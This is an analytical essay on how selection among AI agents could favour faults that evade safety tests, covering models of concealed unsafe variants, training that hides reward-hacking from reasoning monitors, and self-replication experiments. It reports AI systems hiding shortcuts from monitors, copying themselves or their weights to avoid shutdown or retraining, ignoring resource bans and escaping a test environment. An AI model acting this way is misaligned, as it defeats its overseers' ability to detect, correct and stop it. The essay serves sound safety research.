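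Suppose a company has 1,000 variants of an agent. Of these, 900 are safe, 80 have an obvious fault that the company's safety test catches 90 percent of the time, and 20 have a concealed fault that it catches only 5 percent of the time. The test also wrongly fails 1 percent of the safe variants. After the company removes the variants that fail, it has 891 safe ones, 8 with the obvious fault and 19 with the concealed one. The unsafe share has fallen from 10 percent to about 3 percent, so the test is worth running. But most of the remaining unsafe variants have the concealed fault. Engineers would also learn little about this fault from studying the rejects, because only 1 of the 82 has it.

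An oversight-evading variant is one that leaves more copies because checks fail to detect or remove it, whether or not it intends to evade them. How common it becomes depends on how it does over many rounds of testing and copying.

### A model of repeated testing

Take a population with only two types of agent. Safe agents have a payoff of 1, and the test wrongly removes 1 percent of them in each round. Concealed unsafe agents have a payoff of 1.08, meaning that customers would copy them 8 percent more often if there were no test, perhaps because they skip a slow precaution. The test catches 5 percent of them in each round. These numbers are illustrative. The fitness of each type is its payoff multiplied by its chance of passing:

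safe: 1 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.99

concealed: 1.08 × (1 − 0.05) = 1.026

In each round, the ratio of concealed to safe agents grows by a factor of 1.026/0.99, or about 1.036. If concealed agents start as 1 percent of the population, there are 99 safe agents for each of them, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold before they make up half:

ln 99 / ln(1.026/0.99) ≈ 129 rounds

At one round a month, this would take almost 11 years. If the agents were prompts that a company tested and rewrote daily, it would take a little over four months.

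The concealed type stops spreading when its fitness falls to 0.99. At a detection rate of d, its fitness is 1.08 × (1 − d), which equals 0.99 when d is about 8.3 percent. A test that catches one concealed agent in twelve is enough to stop the spread, because the company repeats it every round and the payoff advantage is small. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Detection rate needed to stop the spread | Rounds for concealed agents to reach half |
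|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 129 |
| Concealed agents have a payoff of 1.02 | 2.9% | They decline |
| Concealed agents have a payoff of 1.20 | 17.5% | 33 |
| The test never fails a safe agent | 7.4% | 179 |
| The test fails 5% of safe agents | 12.0% | 60 |
| The test catches 8% of concealed agents | 8.3% | 1,266 |
| The test catches 10% of concealed agents | 8.3% | They decline |
| Concealed agents start at 0.1% | 8.3% | 193 |

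To spread, unsafe agents that escape detection also need some advantage with customers, or a trait that tends to go with one, as inaccuracy went with brevity in the token market. If concealed agents had the same payoff as safe ones, they would decline whenever the test caught them more often than it wrongly failed safe agents. If their advantage were 50 percent instead of 8, the test would have to catch about a third of them in every round to stop them spreading.

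False alarms help the concealed type because they remove safe agents that compete with it. A stricter test will usually catch more unsafe agents but also reject more safe ones, so it can help the concealed type if it rejects enough additional safe agents. Starting from a smaller share delays the type's spread only modestly. If one agent in a million were concealed at first, the type would still reach half the population in about 387 rounds.

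Imperfect copying limits the spread of concealed agents, as it does for any favoured variant. If 2 percent of their copies lost the unsafe trait and became ordinary safe agents, the concealed type would level off at 43 percent of the population. If more than about 3.5 percent lost the trait, the concealed type couldn't spread.

The model so far treats all concealed agents alike. Suppose instead that the test catches half of them 10 percent of the time and never catches the other half. The average detection rate is still 5 percent at the start, but concealed agents now reach half the population in 61 rounds instead of 129. By then nearly all of them are the kind the test never catches. The company would also see the failure rate fall from about 1 percent of all agents to about 0.5 percent, even though the unsafe share has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent.

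### Digital organisms and weeds

This kind of selection does not require agents to understand the test or want to pass it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Ofria was studying how they cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so copied themselves faster. To separate this benefit from resistance to harmful mutations, Ofria tried to stop the population from getting any faster.

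Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then unexpectedly began to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Mutants that copied quickly in the main population therefore appeared not to copy at all when tested.

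Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because some mutants performed the tasks only part of the time and so passed by chance. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking copying rates along each lineage, removing in real time any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

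An important difference from a company's safety testing is that the organisms copied themselves and Ofria only removed some of them, whereas people usually decide which AI agents to copy. The story is also one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions for being surprising. The collection is good evidence that such things happen, but we can't infer much from it about how often they do.

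Hand weeding is an older and more familiar case. Farmers pull up plants that don't look like the crop and leave those that do. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes how this practice has selected for weeds that mimic the crop, the opposite of what the farmers wanted. False flax, a weed of flax fields, looks like cultivated flax, matures at about the same time and has seeds of similar size. Some varieties of barnyard grass have come to resemble rice.

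The same review gives herbicide resistance as a more pressing example of how quickly weeds adapt. A resistant weed can look nothing like the crop, but it survives the herbicide even though the farmer knows where it is. The definition of an oversight-evading variant covers both cases, since a check can fail to detect a variant or fail to remove it.

Weeds can evolve to mimic a crop only if they inherit the resemblance. Mispan, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Quantitative Trait Locus and Haplotype Analyses of Wild and Crop-Mimic Traits*, crossed a cultivated rice with a weedy rice from the United States and traced eight crop-like traits and six wild ones to particular regions of the genome. In those regions, 30 percent of the genetic variants in weedy rice resembled the cultivated line's, compared with 7 percent in wild rice. Weedy rice may therefore owe part of its resemblance to shared ancestry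 or crossing with the crop, rather than to many new mutations under weeding. An AI agent could likewise acquire from another lineage, for example through training data, a trait that helps it pass a test, and selection would then only have to spread that trait.

### When the test score is only a proxy

In the detection model, concealed agents spread because customers prefer them. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied a case where harmful traits lack this advantage and persist only because they score well. The simulation contains no language models. Each simulated model has a fixed number of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers attached to it. The alignment signal is what the belief adds to the model's test score, and the true value is the good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive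 and its true value is negative. Models with higher scores are more likely to reproduce, and true value has no effect on reproduction.

In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies, and Eicher varied the correlation ρ between signal and value. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25 percent when signal and value are unrelated, about 10 percent when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. After selection, the unrelated case ended with 34.7 percent deceptive beliefs, averaged over 50 runs. Selection had favoured beliefs with a positive signal, and those included harmful beliefs as well as good ones. When the correlation was perfect, no deceptive beliefs remained.

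The test scores hardly reflected this difference. Average final scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 at every level of correlation, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have known which populations were full of deceptive beliefs. When reproduction depended more strongly on the score, populations reached their final state faster, but that state changed very little.

Eicher next drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high value and a high signal, neutral beliefs were low on both, and beliefs in the deceptive cluster had the same average signal as benign ones but negative value. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of beliefs at the start, about 32 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Comparing these figures overstates the effect of selection. The 10 percent includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32 percent includes every belief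 with a positive signal and a negative value, some of them from the neutral cluster, so part of the gap was probably there from the start.

Without mutation, selection could only change how common the starting beliefs were. Eicher then added mutation by replacing some of the offspring's beliefs with others drawn at random. Under strong selection, this raised the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96. The average true value did not improve. It was slightly negative, and lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

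In the last set of simulations, the evaluators tried to counter deception. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and true value fell by 0.060 compared with a baseline. Making the signal track value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores by 0.101. Combining both interventions with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while scores stayed about the same. The paper's conclusion says all three outcomes improved, but its own statistics show no significant change in the score.

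Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so the simulation can't show whether all three components are necessary. Mutation alone raised scores by 0.150, which may be what offset the loss from better detection. The model is also very abstract. It treats beliefs as independent and averages their contributions to a score, whereas a language model's behaviour in one situation can depend on everything else it has learned. For real agents, the simulation's most useful result may be that a population's scores can be almost useless for judging how many harmful traits it contains.

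### Why rewarded deception grows along with capability

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studied the long run of a process in which AI systems design their successors and people decide which designs get computing power. Harris represents all possible programs as an endless branching tree. Each program can propose various successors with fixed probabilities. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and a lineage never returns to an earlier program. People can't control what a program proposes, but they control its fitness, which here means the computing resources they give to its descendants. The abundance of program m in the next generation is

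y_m(t+1) = Σ_n Q_mn f_n y_n(t)

where y_n(t) is the current abundance of program n, f_n is its fitness, and Q_mn is the probability that it proposes m as a successor. The sum is over all possible parents.

Fitness need not increase in this model. It falls steadily if every program designs a slightly worse successor. The lineages that grow fastest on average over many generations win in the long run, and they may not begin with the fittest program. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. The second lineage is larger after three generations.

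Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. Locking therefore preserves a good design even if later designs are worse. The locked copies with the highest fitness multiply faster than everything else and eventually take over. Companies do something similar when they archive a successful version and keep deploying it while they experiment with new ones.

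To study deception, Harris gives each program two separate parts. One is its genuine capability, and the other is its strategy for deceiving the people who evaluate it. The two contribute to fitness by addition:

f = f_C + f_D

Successors inherit changes in capability and deception independently, so a more deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2. The highest possible fitness is then 12, and the population's average fitness can approach it only if average capability approaches 10 and average deception approaches 2. Selection favours programs that are both capable and deceptive, because they get more computing power than programs that are only one or the other.

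This result depends heavily on assuming that the two parts are independent. If deception took effort or computing power away from capability, a different amount of deception might give the highest total fitness. For example, if every unit of fitness gained by deception removed two units of capability, the fittest programs would be completely honest. If it removed only half a unit, selection would still favour as much deception as possible. Detection has a similar effect, because a strategy that evaluators often catch and punish can reduce fitness. In the detection model, concealment no longer gives an advantage once the test catches more than 8.3 percent of concealed agents.

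The theorem also gives no timescale, since it describes where a population ends up after unlimited generations under a fixed rule for allocating resources. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out how people respond to what they see. The theorem assumes that programs capable of deceiving evaluators are within reach, but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to design one.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of on human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, but Harris notes that programs could still do well for the wrong reasons. Ofria's test involved no human judgement and still selected for organisms that passed it without having the intended trait. Lehman and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers used GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty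 software, on code that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. An automated test checked whether the output was in order. The evolved version passed by always returning an empty list, since an empty list has no numbers out of order.

Even a successful rule can leave some unsafe agents, and averages can hide the danger they pose. Harris shows that if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, the expected outcome can be catastrophic even when almost the whole population is close to the best reachable fitness. A company that halves the share of unsafe agents but runs four times as many agents has twice as many unsafe ones.

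### Training can conceal shortcuts too

A single model can also learn to hide its behaviour during training, without any selection among variants. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another model read it, to find out what led to the answer. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

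Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) estimates what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed a small run that contributed to no released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This comparison is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since shortcuts also increase in ordinary training.

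This change happened within one model, so it is not evidence that a population of agents evolved. In the Price equation, such a change would count as transmission if the company built the next version from the trained model.

It could still affect later selection by making unsafe variants harder to catch. A monitor that detected every shortcut the model mentions, and no others, would catch 88.8 percent of shortcuts at the start of this run and 63.6 percent at the end. Both rates are far above the threshold in the illustrative model, but few real monitors would catch everything a model mentions. A developer who then compared several models and kept those whose reasoning mentioned the fewest shortcuts would favour models that hide their shortcuts as well as models that take few.

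### Could concealment build up over generations?

Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception will evolve in this way. They argue that an AI agent that understands how people select agents and hides its selfish motives to survive "already" has the selfishness that the argument is supposed to explain, so the argument risks being circular. They also think a Darwinian explanation requires more than a single deceptive agent. Each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, and the designers would have to fail to respond effectively at every stage. They know of no compelling reason to expect this, though they accept that AI deception could be catastrophic without being Darwinian.

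The charge of circularity applies only if concealment requires a motive. Ofria's organisms had no motives, and false flax resembles flax without knowing what flax looks like. A variant can spread because customers like its results and the test misses its fault, even if nothing in the variant represents the test. But this kind of selection favours whatever fault is profitable and hard to detect, which may be carelessness about privacy or a habit of skipping checks. It doesn't follow that agents will become selfish or seek power, the conclusion Boudry and Friederich contest.

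Their point about gradual build-up is harder to answer. In the detection model, concealed agents become more common, but no agent is more unsafe than those present at the start. This is sorting, which stops once the best existing variant has spread. A build-up would need a supply of new variants, each slightly more unsafe or harder to detect, that still did well enough with customers to be copied.

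Designers also respond to the harm they see. Suppose the concealed agents in the model do visible harm once they make up 10 percent of the population, which takes about 67 rounds, and the company then improves its test so that it catches 20 percent of them. Their share falls back to 1 percent in about 18 rounds. A late response can work well if the harm is visible and the new test catches the agents responsible. But if the new test is better at catching only half of the concealed variants, and still catches the others 5 percent of the time, those others will make up half the population about 80 rounds later. Fewer incidents in the meantime could persuade the company that it had solved the problem.

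The precedents are mixed. Weeds came to resemble crops while farmers continued to weed, but those farmers were not redesigning a test with knowledge of how selection works. Ofria did redesign one. The organisms kept evolving after the first attempt, but the second stopped them. Ofria had noticed the problem because the copying rate in the main population, which was measured independently of the test, was rising. A company that judges its agents only by the test it uses to select them would have no such warning.

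Researchers could look for a build-up in a company's archive of old agents, if the company had recorded which version came from which. They would need a hidden check, meaning a measure of unsafe behaviour that had never influenced which agents people copied. Each of the following observations would rule out a different innocent explanation.

| Observation over successive generations | Explanation it would count against |
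|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour rises on the hidden check while results on the release test stay level or improve | The release test is a good guide to safety |
| Variants with a larger gap between the two leave more copies | Developers or training are changing all variants in the same direction |
| Copies of those variants keep the gap | The gap is chance, or lasts only for one conversation |
| The gap grows more slowly in parallel lineages copied without regard to the release test | The trend has nothing to do with the test |
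| The gap keeps growing after designers change the test | Designers' responses are enough to stop it |

The parallel lineages matter because agents can change considerably without selection, as they did in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition. The hidden check would also have to be hard for agents to distinguish from ordinary work. Eicher cites a 2025 finding by Needham and colleagues that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so an agent may behave differently in a test than in normal use even before selection acts on that difference.

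A growing gap in a single lineage would be a reason to investigate, but it would not be enough to show selection. Google's training run would have produced the same pattern if the company had saved the model every week and treated the copies as generations. Showing selection requires comparing variants that exist at the same time. If the variants that people copy are regularly those that look safest on the release test and worst on the hidden check, and their copies behave the same way, then selection is favouring concealment. If unsafe behaviour also increases over many such rounds despite changes to the test, the lineage has the kind of build-up that Boudry and Friederich ask for.

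## When agents could spread without human decisions

Selection can favour a hidden fault even when people make every copy. A misleading test may make them choose badly, but they can stop copying an agent at any time. Farmers have similar power over the animals they breed, and biologists call domestic animals feral when they escape this control and breed by themselves. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes house cats as only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them roam unsupervised. Domestication can leave animals and plants less able to live in the wild, but *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral species, notes that some survive there anyway.

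Four steps lead from an agent that people copy to a feral population that evolves:

1. The agent can make a working copy of itself on another computer.
2. It does this when nobody has told it to.
3. It pays for the computers its copies run on.
4. Its copies differ from one another and pass on the differences to their own copies.

An agent's copies become a Darwinian population only with the fourth step. An agent that takes just the first three could fill thousands of servers with identical copies that never evolve.

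Agents could also skip the second and third steps. Whoever writes a computer worm gives it the instruction to spread, and it then runs on its victims' computers. A person could release an AI agent in the same way.

### Copying on instruction

Pan, Dai and colleagues told 32 AI systems to copy themselves onto a second machine (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, March 2025). Each system had ten attempts, and an attempt succeeded if the copy was running by itself and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded seven times. One of the eleven used a model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers supplied the login details for the second machine, so the systems only had to install themselves on a computer they had permission to use.

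RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published a month later, separately tests the skills needed for self-replication, including obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs similar tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that success rates on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

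*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on a harder task. The agents had to break into a server that the researchers had made easy to attack, install a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and check that the copy answered.

| Model | What it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
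| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | A Qwen model | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves because their weights stay on their companies' servers, but their results indicate what an open-weight model with the same skill could do. The two Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, the researchers gave a single prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped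 it.

Each server in these tests had one simple weakness, no defences and a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers told the agent where to find the server. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They also mention an incident from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model exploited real weaknesses and got out of a test environment but didn't copy its weights.

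OpenAI and Anthropic now give self-replication less weight in their release decisions. OpenAI moved it out of the group of capabilities that can delay a release and into a research category. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it as a threshold for one level of stronger safeguards.

### Copying without instruction

The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B copied itself to another server without explicit instructions to do so. The agent had read a file announcing that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently. Its task was to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade, and copying itself was a fairly direct way to do that. The case also involved only one model in one scenario.

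In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on more ordinary work. In one test, each agent ran an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. Starting more copies of a busy service is normal, so the researchers treated only copies beyond what the job needed as a sign of risk. In ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies, exactly enough, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66. Across the study, more than half of the models tended to make too many.

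The researchers also forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20 percent of trials, down from 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did so in every trial. All the copies stayed on computers the researchers managed, so the study is better evidence that agents overuse resources and ignore restrictions than that they tend to escape.

Some models try to escape in experiments designed to provoke it. Air and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

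After the first copy, an agent's own tendencies may matter less than the instructions it inherits. In the chain from Canada to India, each agent passed the original prompt to the next, so an instruction a person gave once reached every descendant. The copies could still refuse that instruction. In another series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62 percent of runs against the first server, in none against the second and in 78 percent against the third. Because a copy that refuses leaves no descendants, selection would favour the more compliant copies if they varied in how readily they refused. A person who wanted an agent to spread could also remove most of the refusals beforehand by fine-tuning.

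### A reproduction number

An agent that rents its computers has to earn more than it spends. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state two conditions for agents that could sustain themselves this way. Their expected income must at least cover their running costs, and they must start new copies faster than other people shut copies down. A reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, combines the two conditions:

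R = (income − running cost) / (copying cost × daily removal rate)

R is the average number of copies an agent pays for before someone removes it. The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1.

Suppose an agent earns $12 a day and spends $10 a day on computing and tools. Its $2 surplus pays for a $40 copy every 20 days. If hosting companies and others remove 2 percent of the agents each day, an agent lasts 50 days on average and makes 2.5 copies in that time, so R is 2.5. The population grows by about 3 percent a day and doubles in a little over three weeks. If they remove 6 percent a day, an agent lasts about 17 days on average and R falls to 0.83, so the population shrinks. The population stops growing when the removal rate reaches 5 percent a day.

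The formula assumes that income and costs are constant, that every copy works and earns as much as its parent from the first day, and that agents spend their whole surplus on copying. It also assumes that every agent is equally likely to be removed each day, and that agents can buy copies in instalments. If agents must instead save the full $40 before copying themselves, and lose their savings when removed, R is about 2.0 at the lower removal rate and 0.41 at the higher one. The population would then shrink at daily removal rates above about 3.4 percent.

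Constant income is the least realistic assumption, because the copies would compete with one another for customers. Suppose customers spend a total of $10,800 a day on what these agents sell. Up to 900 agents can earn $12 each. With 1,000 agents, each earns $10.80 on average and has a surplus of 80 cents. At the lower removal rate, R is then exactly 1 and the population stops growing.

In a crowded market like this, small differences between agents have large effects on R. A variant could double its R by halving its chance of removal, or by cutting its running costs from $10.00 to $9.20, which would double its surplus. If the copies vary and pass on their differences, selection would favour saving money at least as readily as avoiding removal. An agent that paid another model to check its work for mistakes might leave more copies if it stopped.

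Air and colleagues estimate that renting a suitable computer for Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. There is little evidence that agents can reliably earn that much. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. They also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents' skills and costs have changed quickly since then, so neither figure is a good guide to what an agent could earn now.

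An agent that steals computing power pays no rent, and its R depends on how often it finds suitable machines. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half of the copies within that time and a third of break-ins succeeded, as with Qwen3.6-27B in the tests, each copy would have to find a suitable machine at least every five days or so for R to exceed 1. Real servers have better defences than the test machines, so a copy would probably have to find machines much more often. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that defenders would learn from the first break-ins and fix the same weakness elsewhere.

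### Designs for self-funding agents

*Self-Sovereign Agent* is a proposal without a working system. It describes four levels of independence. At the first, a sponsor pays for the agent. At the second, the agent earns enough to pay its own costs but depends on one host. At the third, it rents computers and copies itself to them. Rana and Singh would forbid high-impact agents to do this on their own. At the fourth, the agent also revises its strategies and code, tests the changes and reverses those that make things worse.

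Agents could start to evolve at the fourth level. A capable agent could write a better sales strategy and pass it to its copies, which could then improve it in different ways. Qu and colleagues say that reliable self-modification remains difficult because a change that helps with one task often makes the agent worse at others.

Who controls the money would affect whether people could stop such a population. In one arrangement, each copy has its own account and keeps everything it earns. In another, all the copies share an account with the developer, who can slow their reproduction by withdrawing money. In a third, each copy has a private account and pays the developer a share of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first, since developers have a reason to build them. The third would give developers an income from agents they couldn't easily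 stop.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents and tests EternalSeedBox, a program that manages its own reproduction. It rents a server, shares freely licensed videos and holds its own Bitcoin. It follows fixed financial rules and doesn't use a language model to make decisions. Every twelve hours it checks its funds and extends its lease if necessary. If it can also afford a copy and still keep a reserve, it rents another server, installs itself there and gives the copy 40 percent of its remaining Bitcoin. A server that is nearly out of money sends what is left to the richest live server it has a record of and lets its lease expire.

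The researchers ran the actual program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the market where it would rent servers. Starting with €10,000, the population grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it maintained between 40 and 80 servers over 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The program can therefore manage its own reproduction if enough money comes in, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would pay enough.

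EternalSeedBox also barely takes the fourth step. Each copy inherits its parent's caution setting with a small random change. After paying for a copy, the least cautious servers must have enough money left to run for 81 days, and the most cautious enough for 114. Selection favoured less cautious servers, which copied themselves sooner when money was plentiful. Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected cautious lineages to survive better when income stopped, but those lineages did not.

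This is a Darwinian population, but it can hardly evolve anything new, because caution is the only trait that varies. The copying rule also moves each copy's caution a fifth of the way back toward the founder's value of 0.5, so a server with a caution of 0.35 has copies that average 0.38. This transmission bias works against selection for lower caution. The population isn't feral, because every server checks the project's code once a minute and installs any update, which lets whoever controls the code change all the servers at once.

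### The debate over how near this is

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, and that selection in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems. Boudry responded with a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, condensed from the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their reply on 2 July.

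Both sides consider uncontrolled reproduction dangerous. Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but finds it plausible that someone will eventually release them anyway, by accident or on purpose. He accepts the article's warning that imperfect attempts to eradicate feral agents would select for those best able to survive, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose defenders raise the removal rate in the earlier example from 2 to 6 percent a day, but one variant avoids the new measures. R falls to 0.83 for the other agents and stays at 2.5 for the variant, which then has fewer competitors.

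Researchers disagree about how close we are to a population of agents that could spread without human decisions. Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have broken into computers to do so, citing experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues. The experiments are good evidence of unprompted replication, since Pan's agent was instructed to keep the system running, but not of unprompted break-ins, since Air's agents were instructed to break in and copy themselves. The reply grants that the behaviour didn't evolve, but argues that it still makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

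The original article asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment" for AI, after the Chinese city where Covid-19 first appeared. Boudry objected that the virus's lineage had undergone selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. This difference is real but may not matter much for how fast an escaped agent could spread. The virus's ancestors had to evolve the ability to infect cells, but developers have already given agents many of the skills they would need to spread, because the same skills are useful for writing software and testing its security. Claude Opus's score on Air and colleagues' test rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months without selection in the wild.

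The history of domestication is better evidence about motives. Boudry expects self-preservation and a desire for dominance to arise only if someone programs them in or if blind selection continues for thousands of generations. If that is right, a newly escaped agent might spread widely without resisting people in any sophisticated way, and defenders would have some time to remove it before it evolved to be more dangerous.

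The two sides also disagree about whether breeding is safe. People have mostly bred animals and plants for traits such as milk yield or fur colour, which don't affect who controls their reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability has let people control other species. Boudry replies that decades of selection for better play have produced chess programs far stronger than any person and no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that can write software and rent servers has abilities that would also help it reproduce. The chess example is therefore weak evidence about whether such an agent would stay under control.

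Müller and colleagues add that breeders can test only how a complex AI system behaves, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At a million tasks a day, that would be 300 failures a day, even if the tests matched its real work perfectly. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders also worked for a long time without understanding genetics. In their case the risk was tolerable because a dog with an unexpected fault could harm only the people and animals near it.

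Anyone can modify and copy open-weight models. The original article compares this to ecology more than to husbandry. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of people bred without any central plan, and argues that people's different preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. This is a good argument against the claim that selection will push all AI in one direction, but it doesn't rule out AI going feral, which would take only one escaped lineage. If 1,000 independent developers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a self-replicating agent in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 percent.

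Boudry doubts that even a feral population would be catastrophic. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have adapted to each other for decades without a disaster, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Domesticated AI systems could also help people track down feral ones. The exception would be an AI that improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which Boudry considers very implausible.

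The comparison with parasites works best for agents that depend on people, as self-funding agents depend on customers. Agents that no longer needed customers would be more like competitors. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that AI and humanity share resources, and that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. Competitors can cause extinctions. Boudry mentions that humans wiped out several species of large animals, but argues that those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI would have to compete with AI systems on people's side. This argument depends on people keeping control of AI systems at least as capable as the feral ones.

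The last disagreement is over what to do under this uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that the principle tends to ignore the benefits of new technology, and blames the principle for avoidable deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. Boudry is more sympathetic to a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks, but questions whether AI experts know enough about how living things acquire goals to judge that risk.

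Both sides of this dispute support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would hinder legitimate users very little. The dispute matters much more for the measure that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider most important, absolute and complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Applying that control to every model that people can now download and copy would end open-weight AI in its present form. Whether the benefit would justify that loss depends on how likely one thinks a feral population is.

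## When a group of agents becomes a single unit of selection

Anyone who wants to control how AI systems reproduce has to decide what counts as one system. Companies often run agents in teams, with one agent planning, several doing the work and another checking it. They can copy a whole team as easily as a single agent. If they copied only whole teams, selection would act on teams, and agents would evolve only as parts of a team.

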